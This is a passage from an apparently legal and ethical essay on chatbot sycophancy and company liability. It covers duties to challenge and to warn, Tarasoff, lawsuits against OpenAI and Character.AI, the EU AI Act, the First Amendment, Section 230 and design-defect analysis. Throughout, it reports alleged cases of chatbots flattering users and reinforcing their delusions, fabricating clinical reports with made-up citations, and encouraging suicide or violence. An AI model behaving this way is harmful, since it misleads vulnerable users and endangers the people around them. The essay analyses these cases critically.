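Caulfield is right that a general duty to challenge would make chatbots maddening, but accepting a premise is different from vouching for it. The spreadsheet can use your income figure without endorsing it, and a chatbot can write Martin's letter without telling him that Neil is a thief. So the objection is strong against the third duty but barely applies to the first two. Caulfield thinks corrections about money and health are often welcome, and that a chatbot should probably mention when a conspiracy isn't real. He would also like software to stop presenting its output as someone's opinion, which would make users less likely to mistake it for agreement.

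A chatbot also knows about the user's life only from what the user tells it, as Lucy Osler has pointed out. According to Law360, the plaintiff in the North Carolina murder-plot suit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusion that her husband was abusive. A woman whose husband really was abusive might tell the chatbot the same things. If the chatbot questioned whether the abuse had happened, it might protect some innocent husbands but harm women who are in danger.

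How a chatbot challenges people matters, and suggesting a way to check a suspicion is usually better than expressing doubt about it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 100 employees suspect their managers of fraud, as Priya does, and 40 of them are right. A chatbot that simply argues with all of them might persuade half to drop the matter. That would spare 30 innocent managers but let 20 real frauds continue. Now suppose the chatbot instead suggests a check, such as looking up the supplier, that clears 80% of the innocent managers and only 10% of the guilty ones. Then 48 employees would drop a false suspicion and only four would drop a true one.

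### Interrupting and referring

Leo's case best supports the fourth duty. By the fourth night, arguing with him is unlikely to help much, and a chatbot that is always available gives him a reason not to sleep. It would do better to stop discussing the battery, say plainly that his lack of sleep is worrying, and urge him to call a doctor or someone he trusts before he sells anything.

In July 2026, a California man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT deepened the intense delusions he shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. OpenAI generally argues in such cases that it shouldn't be legally liable for what users do.

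Referrals can also fail. Adam Raine, a California teenager, killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Even if the count is right, it doesn't settle whether the company did enough. A referral may do little good if the next reply reinforces the problem again, and a chatbot that has already made the same suggestion many times ought to try something else. Raine's death doesn't prove that referrals are useless, since they may well have helped other people.

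Interruption can hurt people who depend on a chatbot. Manzini and colleagues note that when the maker of Replika removed some of its companions' features, users felt that they had lost their best friend. A user who gets an unwelcome helpline number may also switch to a chatbot that doesn't offer one, though this possibility only partly excuses the first company for not trying.

For everyone else, the duty mostly produces the wrong response. Referring Grace to a psychiatrist because she thinks God speaks to her would be offensive. Referring Priya could also harm her, because employers sometimes dismiss whistleblowers as unstable, and her manager could cite the chatbot's advice as evidence that she is.

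To tell Leo from Grace, the system would have to monitor their private conversations over several nights for changes such as less sleep, faster messages and bigger plans. Manzini and colleagues recommend monitoring for harm after release, but with appropriate consent, and they doubt that accepting terms of service once is enough, since people often don't read them. One solution would be to ask Leo for consent when he is well, and let him choose what should count as a warning sign and whom the company should contact. But many people who are about to have their first episode would never sign up.

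### Warning others

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned her or her parents, and he killed her about two months later.

American law generally imposes no duty to protect a stranger from someone else. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, such as by warning her or telling the police. The court accepted that confidentiality matters in therapy but thought a person's life could matter more.

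The rule is narrow. In 1980 the same court found that a county had no duty to warn when it released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and who then killed one. California later restricted therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Some states, including Texas in 1999, have rejected the duty altogether.

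Even if a chatbot company had the same duties as a California therapist, it wouldn't have had to warn Neil, because Martin never threatened him. The published chats wouldn't have triggered a duty to warn Suzanne Adams either, since they contain no discussion of killing her. Amplification mostly happens before anyone makes a threat, and often no one ever makes one.

A company also has far more users than a therapist has patients. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and a detector catches nine in ten of them while wrongly flagging one innocent user in 1,000. Among ten million users, it would find 90 of the 100 people planning attacks and flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the company warned the police every time, fewer than one warning in a hundred would be correct. The innocent people would include novelists and people like Frank who rant about politicians. Human reviewers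 could correct many of these mistakes, but only by reading thousands of private chats.

The comparison with therapists omits a point in victims' favour. The psychologist hadn't made Poddar dangerous, so Tarasoff's parents had to rely on his special relationship with Poddar to argue that he had a duty to act. If a chatbot has helped to make a user dangerous, its maker is closer to someone who created the danger, and so has a reason to warn that an uninvolved listener doesn't have.

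### The Jane Doe suit

The closest case to *Tarasoff* is perhaps that of a woman suing OpenAI in San Francisco as Jane Doe. Her complaint, filed on 9 April 2026, says that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, and helped him stalk her. If her allegations are true, OpenAI failed to do all five things on the list.

According to the complaint, as reported in the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026), GPT-4o supported the man's belief that he had found a trillion-dollar cure for sleep apnoea and agreed that helicopters were watching him. It allegedly rated him a "level 10 in sanity" when he questioned his own mental state, and wrote dozens of clinical-looking reports on Doe with made-up citations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports the complaint's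 allegation that he sent such reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

The case is unusual because OpenAI was allegedly warned about the man. Doe says OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and shut his account. A human reviewer restored it the next day, although his chats named people he was targeting and one was titled "Violence list expansion." Doe says she later sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, and that the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

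OpenAI said that it was reviewing the complaint, had suspended the relevant accounts, and had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. It told the court that it suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. This seems to conflict with Doe's claim that she had notified OpenAI earlier, unless OpenAI meant something narrower by "the situation". A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs.

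Outside lawyers disagreed about her chances. Robert Tauler told the Daily Journal that the causal link was "very attenuated". Nathan Mubasher thought the decision to restore the account would be much harder to defend than anything the chatbot wrote, because a person who had the facts made it.

Mubasher's point also seems right morally. Most objections to a duty to warn concern strangers, uncertain threats and mass surveillance. These objections are weak if the company had already read the chats and the likely victim had written to it herself. OpenAI could also have kept the account closed without disclosing anything.

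### Two mass shootings

The Florida State University case is harder for the plaintiffs on this point. According to Jeff Martin's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (2026), Vandana Joshi alleges in her suit that Phoenix Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She argues that OpenAI should have given ChatGPT a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate. News From The States (2026) reported that her lawyers fault the company for making a product that could not or would not push back harder, so they are also invoking a duty to challenge. Ikner has pleaded not guilty.

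Law360 reported that OpenAI denied foresight and any duty to warn in a September 2026 motion. That denial is strongest if we look at one message at a time, since thousands of students might ask when the student union is busy. It would be weaker if the same person had also asked about ammunition and how attacks get media attention, as the authorities say he did. Even then, the potential victims were a crowd, while *Tarasoff* was about one identifiable woman. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

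OpenAI has similarly argued that it had no duty to warn police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, and staff had debated whether to call the police, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. The province, which is also suing, alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to call the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

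Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September. In a version made public in December, the company denies having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". It also says ChatGPT refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). She eventually complained about the new version of ChatGPT and said she would use other AI tools, and OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

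These figures help OpenAI answer the charge that its chatbot encouraged her. They help less on whether OpenAI should have warned someone, because a company might worry about a user its chatbot had to refuse 1,800 times. A judge has refused to keep the chats sealed but doesn't seem to have decided whether OpenAI had to warn anyone.

### The European test

European law approaches the problem from the other end, by asking what the AI did to the user's decision. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans an AI system if four conditions hold:

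1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing his ability to make an informed decision.
3. He therefore takes a decision he would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to him or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The fourth condition protects Neil as well as Martin. Tappin, citing the European Commission's guidelines, says that the ban can apply without intent, so the first condition doesn't necessarily exempt companies just because nobody sets out to manipulate Martin. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but Tappin knew of no major enforcement case by mid-2026.

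The third condition is the hardest to apply to amplification. It is fairly easy to apply when the chatbot introduces the suspicion, because a man with no suspicion of Neil wouldn't have gone to confront him that evening. If Martin already had the suspicion, he might have confronted Neil anyway, but a month later, in a better mood and with the roofer's invoice in his hand. Whether that is the same decision depends on how precisely we describe it, because without the chatbot Martin might still have confronted Neil, but not gone round alone, certain of his guilt. It also depends on what we compare the chatbot with, since a friend might have egged him on too.

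The condition also exempts some bad behaviour. A chatbot that invents an accomplice for a man who has already made up his mind breaks the first of the five duties, but it may not have changed his decision. A regulator could check for invented evidence by reading the chatbot's replies, and for excess confidence by comparing what it tells Martin with what it tells someone who trusts Neil. To apply Article 5(1)(a) to Martin, the regulator would have to work out what he would have done if the conversation had gone differently.

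Experiments on large groups could show that an agreeable chatbot leads more people to confront their relatives than a less agreeable one does. Such evidence might be enough for a regulator who wants to ban a design, but it wouldn't settle Martin's case.

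## Whether the law treats the reply as a product, as speech or as the user's own content

If Neil sued the company in the United States, its lawyers would try to end the case before a jury heard any evidence about Martin. They could argue that a chatbot's reply isn't a product, which would defeat a claim under the rules on defective products. They could also argue that the First Amendment to the Constitution protects the reply as speech. A third possible argument is that the reply merely repeats what Martin typed, in which case a 1996 law might shield the company.

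Each defence is easier to judge when a chatbot introduces a belief. If it tells a man who suspects nobody that his brother is a thief, it has made a specific false claim that didn't come from him. When a chatbot amplifies a belief the user already holds, much of the content came from the user, and the fault may lie in the chatbot's general readiness to agree rather than in any one statement. The outcome is then harder to predict, though this doesn't always help the company.

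### Mushrooms and maps

Strict liability for defects applies only to products, so if the reply isn't one, Neil would probably have to prove that the company was careless.

The leading case on books is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Two mushroom hunters relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. The court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because product liability law covers physical things, not the ideas in a book. The plaintiffs suggested an exception for books that give instructions for dangerous activities, but the judges thought nobody could draw a clear line between a book on how to exercise properly and one on how to live a good life.

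The judges also held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The Ninth Circuit followed the same rule for car-repair manuals in *Sinai v. Mitchell Books*. So a publisher may owe nothing to a reader who was poisoned because of its book.

The mushroom hunters' stronger argument was that several courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. The judges replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia was more like a book about how to use one. They added that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might count as a product.

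This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, which is software that produces something like a book. If Martin asks it to add up the withdrawals and it gets the total wrong, it resembles a faulty compass, but if he asks whether Neil is honest and it says no, it is closer to the encyclopedia.

OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in court filings. An article in the National Law Review says this description would be decisive if a court accepted it, because product liability doesn't cover services. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, agrees that courts have usually viewed software as a service. But the California case he cites was about tax on programs supplied on punch cards, so it is weak authority for a dispute over a death.

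### What the judge decided in Garcia

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, spent months talking to characters on the app Character.AI and fell in love with one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024 he told the chatbot that he would come home to her, then asked what she would say if he could do so right now. It replied "please do my sweet king", and he killed himself moments later. He was the first to speak of coming home in that exchange, so the reply arguably amplified his own idea.

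Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they could support a case, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

Conway held that the app was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not as far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The design defects Garcia alleged were that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters that stuttered and said "uhm" like people. She also objected to what the characters had said about sex and suicide, which was expression. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's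 app for distracting the driver. She reasoned that Setzer's harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

Garcia's negligence claim, which doesn't depend on the product question, also survived. The company had never had custody of Setzer, but under Florida law a duty can arise when someone creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it. That reasoning could help Vandana Joshi, whose suit over the Florida State University shooting is also in a Florida federal court, though other judges don't have to follow it. Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the app's maker. Unlike Twitter in *Taamneh*, Google had allegedly tailored its services to the company it was accused of helping.

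JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle the case in January 2026 and that the court dismissed it, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause. Because there was no trial, the ruling is one trial judge's view of untested allegations.

### Is "agrees too readily" a design or an idea?

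Conway's distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check. It is much harder to apply to sycophancy, which results from how a company trains its model but appears only in what the model writes.

There is a good case for calling a chatbot's readiness to agree part of its design. That readiness exists before the user types anything, and it comes from choices such as OpenAI's decision to reward replies that got a thumbs-up. A company can also measure it with pairs of invented users and reduce it without deciding which ideas the chatbot may express.

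The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks the distinction is illusory. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that designing an app is a form of expression. The first point seems wrong about age checks, since we can tell that an app lacks one without reading any conversations. But it is a strong objection to a claim about sycophancy, because Neil's lawyers would have to show a jury what the chatbot wrote and explain why it should have written something else.

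How the law treats the reply might depend on how Neil frames his complaint. If he objects that the chatbot called him a thief, his complaint is about an idea, but if he objects that it would have backed Martin's suspicion of anyone, whatever the bank statements showed, his complaint is about how the chatbot works. A chatbot that always agrees with its user is defective even when the user happens to be right.

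Product law may therefore apply more easily when an AI amplifies a user's idea than when it introduces one. A single false accusation resembles the mistake in the mushroom book, while a pattern of agreeing regardless of the evidence is more like a broken instrument. Neil would still have to prove that the pattern made the product defective and led to his injury.

### Songs, films and incitement

Even if the chatbot is a product, the company can invoke the First Amendment. The amendment limits the government, but it also applies to private suits because a court that awards damages for speech is using the government's power to punish that speech.

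In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction, holding that a state can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Martin's chatbot would fall far short of this test. Its replies never mentioned violence, and over six weeks they reassured him about his instincts without calling for anything to happen that night.

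Courts have used the same test, or similar reasoning, to reject suits over entertainment. In 1988 a California appeal court dismissed a claim by the parents of a young man who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne, whose songs include "Suicide Solution". The judges found nothing in the lyrics that directed anyone to kill himself at once. In another case, a couple who had repeatedly watched the film *Natural Born Killers* shot a Louisiana woman, who sued its makers. The courts first let her try to prove that the makers had intended to inspire such crimes, then ruled against her in 2002. According to Courthouse News, Character's lawyers cited the suit over Osbourne's song and another over the game Dungeons & Dragons, and argued that "the medium makes no difference".

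The medium seems to make some difference. Osbourne recorded the same song for everyone, and it couldn't answer a listener who said he was frightened. A chatbot's reply to Martin is about his own brother and responds to what he has just typed. That makes it more like a private conversation, which courts don't always protect as free speech. Michelle Carter's free-speech defence failed, although she had only talked and sent messages.

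Publishers and broadcasters have also occasionally lost. A Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to whoever first found its travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing after him forced another driver off the road. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station in 1975. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals.

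These cases offer little help to someone like Neil. The station urged people to hurry and the manual gave instructions, but Martin's chatbot mostly told him he was right. The Florida State University allegations about guns and timing are closer to the manual, though OpenAI has made no such concession. The incitement test most strongly protects encouragement that falls short of a plan or an instruction, and a lot of amplification is of this kind.

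A chatbot's developer is more exposed to a defamation claim when the chatbot introduces a false accusation than when it only encourages the user's suspicion, because defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation. "Neil is stealing from you" is such a statement, whoever suspected it first, while "Your instincts are good" isn't about Neil. The developer can still win, as OpenAI did in Georgia in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the judge found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would take its output as stating actual facts. Martin, however, took his chatbot's reply as fact.

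### Is a flattering reply anyone's speech?

All of this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia*, Conway said she was "not prepared" at that stage of the case to hold that it was. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, and compared the company to a beer seller who had challenged, on customers' behalf, a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. However, she thought speech has to express something, and that the defendants hadn't explained how a chatbot's words do so.

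She drew on a remark by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett suggested that if a platform's owners decide to exclude a message and write an algorithm to do it, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. An algorithm that shows users whatever they will probably like might be different.

Goldman replies that strings of words are speech by definition, and that the real question is who is speaking. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free-speech organisation, answers this by arguing that developers make expressive decisions when they train and fine-tune a model, and that the model's output conveys those decisions.

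Sycophancy is a problem for that answer. If a chatbot tells Martin that Neil is guilty and tells a trusting relative that Neil is innocent, it is hard to say what opinion its maker is expressing. A federal judge in California reasoned similarly about social media feeds in August 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), he called a feed "a mirror" of users' own interests and concluded that the platforms couldn't claim it as their speech. The platforms have appealed.

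The mirror argument doesn't settle whether a reply is speech, because speech doesn't have to express the speaker's own view. A greeting card is speech even though the company that made it has no opinion of the recipient. Users might also have a right to hear replies that express nobody's view, though Goldman admits to being uncomfortable celebrating that right when the listener was allegedly addicted to the replies.

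A better reason to protect even flattering replies is that somebody would otherwise have to decide when a chatbot agrees too much. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, warns that governments could use control over AI to distort how people understand the past and present. An official who disliked Frank's party might well rule that a chatbot had helped too readily with his leaflet. Awarding Neil damages for a broken jaw is a much narrower use of power, but enough such awards might lead companies to make their chatbots overly cautious with everyone.

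### Whose words are they?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a man defames his neighbour on Facebook, she can sue him but not Meta. The protection doesn't cover content that the service helped to create.

To decide whether a service did that, courts ask if it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The test comes mainly from a 2008 Ninth Circuit case about Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates. The site made users state their sex and whether they had children, then used the answers to match them, allegedly in breach of housing law. It lost its protection for those questions but kept it for what users wrote in an open comments box. The judges also gave an example that closely resembles Neil's case. An editor who corrects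 the spelling in a user's message stays protected, but one who deletes the "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork has helped to create the libel.

Suppose Martin tells a chatbot, "Neil made three big withdrawals and got touchy when I asked. I half wonder if he's stealing." The chatbot could reply in several ways.

The reply might only restate that Neil made three large withdrawals and was touchy about them, and that Martin half wonders whether Neil is stealing. This is the company's best case, because everything in the reply came from Martin. It is still an odd use of Section 230, which normally protects a service that passes one person's words to other people, not back to the person who wrote them. Small changes in wording could also matter. Writing that Martin has "realised" Neil is stealing would turn his doubt into a fact, much as the editor changed the meaning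 by deleting "not".

Now suppose the chatbot adds that Neil's wife, whom Martin never mentioned, is probably hiding the money. Section 230 should give the company little help, because no one else had accused her. The company might say that the accusation came from the people whose text the model learned from, but *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that these models generally predict new text instead of copying any particular work. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that introduces the whole suspicion.

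The difficult reply is the one that tells Martin his instincts are good and Neil is almost certainly guilty. It adds certainty to an accusation Martin had already made. If Neil argues that Martin attacked him because Martin no longer had doubts, the added certainty caused the harm and looks like a material contribution. The company would answer that its chatbot is a neutral tool that encourages everyone alike. According to Crowell & Moring, courts have accepted that argument for features that recommend groups or send notifications. Unlike the chatbot's reply, though, a notification doesn't tell the user he is right.

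Recent rulings have mostly gone against immunity. In March 2026 a federal judge in California let a suit against Meta proceed on the theory that its AI tools had helped create unlawful advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the judge made no findings of fact and that other courts needn't follow the decision. The next month, Massachusetts' highest court held that Section 230 didn't block a claim that Instagram's design harms children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026). If courts come to see a chatbot's excessive agreement as a design flaw, it may not matter much whose words it was agreeing with.

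AI companies have relied little on Section 230 so far. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* says it has not been central to the injury suits against them, and recalls that Altman seemed to distance the industry from it at a 2023 Senate hearing. Companies may be cautious partly because it is hard to reconcile with the free-speech defence. Section 230 doesn't cover a company's own expression, so a company that calls a reply the user's content will find it hard to claim the reply as its own speech too. In their follow-up article, Crowell & Moring warn that features which add to what users provide could lose both protections. A sycophantic reply is a likely candidate, since it follows the user too closely to express the company's view but adds too much to be the user's own words.

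Defendants can argue in the alternative, and users' right to receive speech doesn't depend on who the speaker is. Neil's lawyers would also have to balance conflicting arguments. To bring the chatbot under product law, they would play down its words, but to get past Section 230, they might have to stress that it wrote something of its own.

### What courts had decided by December 2026

Plaintiffs won a partial victory in *Garcia* on whether a chatbot is a product, but no appeal court appears to have ruled on that question. No court seems to have decided whether a chatbot's general tendency to agree with users counts as part of its design or as part of the ideas it expresses.

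Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. Conway left the question open. Character asked in June 2025 for permission to appeal immediately, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025), and the settlement later ended the case. The next ruling could come from the Florida State University suit, where Joshi and OpenAI disagree about whether the First Amendment protects the company. The National Law Review expects the consolidated California cases against OpenAI to raise the speech question too, and possibly Section 230.

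In August 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that courts had yet to resolve whether Section 230 applies to generative AI features that transform or summarise content. The federal suit by Soelberg's estate hasn't settled any of the three questions. Courthouse News reported that the judge let the suit continue, but decided only that it needn't wait for or give way to a similar case in state court.

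## When agreeing with the user counts as a design defect

Suppose a court accepts that Martin's chatbot is a product and rejects the company's free-speech defence. Neil still has to prove that something was wrong with the chatbot and that the fault led to his broken jaw. If he sues for negligence, he has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, he only has to show that the product was defective, however careful the company was.

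For example, good test results before OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o would help the company in a negligence case, where jurors judge how it behaved, but less in a strict liability case, where they would look mainly at the model it released. The two claims overlap a good deal in disputes about design, though, because it is hard to call a design unreasonable without implying that its designers acted unreasonably.

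The law firm Anderson Kill lists three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a mistake in building the product, such as a car that leaves the factory without a bolt. A design defect affects every car of that model. A marketing defect is a missing or inadequate warning. Sycophancy fits best as a design defect because, unlike the missing bolt, it is in every copy of the product. A plaintiff could also argue that it is a manufacturing defect, since OpenAI's own published guidelines for its models rule out sycophancy and a flattering reply therefore departs from the intended design.

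### What ordinary users expect

California, where both estates are suing, gives plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect, both from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The state's Supreme Court later limited the expectations test to dangers that people can judge from everyday experience. Drivers know that a car shouldn't explode at a red light, but not how well a wheel bracket should hold up in a particular crash. To judge the bracket, a jury needs to hear from engineers and weigh the design's risks against its benefits.

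Some sycophantic replies look like the exploding car. Soelberg's estate alleges that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to validate paranoid delusions and put the user's relatives in danger, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Put that way, the claim is hard to dispute. But nobody told Martin that his brother was an assassin. He got six weeks of mild agreement, which is closer to the wheel bracket because an ordinary person may have no settled view of how much agreement is too much.

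People can enjoy a product without expecting its dangers, just as a driver may love his car's acceleration and still be surprised when the pedal sticks. This matters because a company would also say that people expect a friendly assistant to be supportive and like it when it is. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support this, since participants trusted the endorsing chatbot more. But Martin liked hearing that his instincts were good because he took it for an honest opinion, and he didn't expect the chatbot to say so regardless of the facts.

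The test can protect later users less than earlier ones. As the press writes more about flattering chatbots, ordinary people come to expect flattery, so a flattering chatbot meets their expectations more easily without being any safer. A company could even improve its legal position by becoming notorious for its chatbot's flattery.

Neil can probably still bring his claim even though he never used the chatbot and so had no expectations of it. In 1969 California's Supreme Court let people in an oncoming car sue the maker of a car whose drive shaft had failed. The court said that bystanders may deserve more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect what they buy.

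### Whether a safer design is worth its cost

The other test compares the design with a safer one. The figures below are invented, but they show how the comparison works.

A hypothetical chatbot has 100 million users and is involved in 3 severe harms per million users each year. A less agreeable version would cut this to 1 per million, preventing 200 severe harms a year. At $5 million per harm, that saves $1 billion. Users would enjoy the new version less, a loss worth $3 per user each year, or $300 million in total. The redesign is worth $700 million a year more than it costs, so the original design looks defective.

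Changing one figure at a time can reverse the answer:

| Change | Harm avoided | Value lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $300 million | Redesign ahead by $700 million |
| Harm falls only from 3 to 2.5 per million | $250 million | $300 million | Redesign behind by $50 million |
| Each user loses $12 instead of $3 | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | Redesign behind by $200 million |
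| Each severe harm costs $13 million | $2.6 billion | $300 million | Redesign ahead by $2.3 billion |

The cost of a harm is probably the least troublesome input, because courts are used to putting prices on injuries. Still, $5 million is high for a broken jaw and low for a killing, since the US Department of Transportation has valued preventing a death at more than $13 million.

The rate of harm is much harder to measure. Severe harms are so rare that the expected result of a trial with a million users per group would be three cases in one group and one in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To tell the two designs apart reliably, a company would need roughly eight million users per group for a year. Only a very large company could run that trial, and it would have to find out what users did after they closed the app. In practice, experts would argue from smaller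 studies of milder effects, such as how sure people felt after a quarrel.

Jurors could also disagree about what the $3 represents. If users value agreement because they think it is honest, part of their enjoyment rests on a mistake, and it isn't obvious that a court should count that part as a benefit. But some of the lost value is real. A chatbot that doubts everyone will doubt Priya, who is right about her manager, and a woman whose husband really beats her. Any injuries they suffer as a result should count against the redesign.

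Even if everyone agreed on the figures, adding up the benefits and harms would let a small pleasure for 100 million people outweigh injuries to a few hundred, some of whom never used the product. Anyone who thinks Neil has a right not to be put at risk for other people's amusement will object. The law accepts this kind of trade-off for cars and kitchen knives, but those products provide more useful benefits than flattery.

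With inputs this uncertain, who bears the burden of proof may decide the case. In California, the company bears it once the plaintiff shows that the design injured him. In many other states, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

### The less agreeable model as evidence

A company's later release of a less agreeable chatbot is the simplest evidence that it could have built one earlier. GPT-5, which OpenAI said it had designed to be less sycophantic, came out two days after police found the bodies of Suzanne Adams and her son. A model takes far longer than two days to build, so OpenAI must have known a good deal about reducing sycophancy while Soelberg was still chatting to GPT-4o. This doesn't prove that it had a finished alternative in July.

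A less sycophantic model isn't necessarily a safe one. The August version of GPT-5 did badly on OpenAI's own test of difficult mental health conversations, and a later version did far better. OpenAI could argue that the safer design Soelberg needed didn't exist until October. His estate could reply that OpenAI needed only about two months to make the change once it tried.

Whether a jury hears about the later models may depend on the court. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use an improvement made after an injury to prove that the earlier product was defective, because that would discourage companies from fixing things. They can allow such evidence to show that a safer design was feasible, if the company disputes this. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict liability. So Adams's estate, which sued in state court,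 may be able to present GPT-5 as evidence of a defect even if Soelberg's estate, in federal court, cannot.

Plaintiffs have also proposed more specific alternatives. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who killed himself in 2025, allege that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm, flag crises for escalation and use safeguards already used elsewhere, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). These features are easier to describe to a jury than a change in how readily a chatbot agrees. None of them would have helped Neil, because nothing Martin typed looked like a crisis.

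Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, predicts that plaintiffs will show juries internal emails, test results and comparisons between what a company released and what it could have released. It expects the defence to stress unpredictability and the user's own choices. The guide warns that jurors may then replace engineering judgement with hindsight. This worry about hindsight is more justified for OpenAI's April launch than for the earlier version it restored.

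### Warnings

A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. In a negligence claim, courts ask whether a reasonable company would have given the warning. In a strict liability claim, California courts ask whether the company knew of the danger or could have known of it from the best scientific knowledge of the time.

A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would have done little to help Martin, because it suggests that the errors are random, when the danger is that they favour what he already thinks. A useful warning would tell him that the chatbot tends to agree with its user and would probably have agreed with his brother too.

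Neil would have to show that such a warning would have made a difference. Shamblin's parents allege that proper warnings would have made their son more sceptical and led him to seek help from people around him. The evidence for warnings is mixed. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who were ideal reasoners, and those who knew about sycophancy spiralled much less often, but some still did. A man who thinks his printer is spying on him might also believe that the warning is part of the scheme against him.

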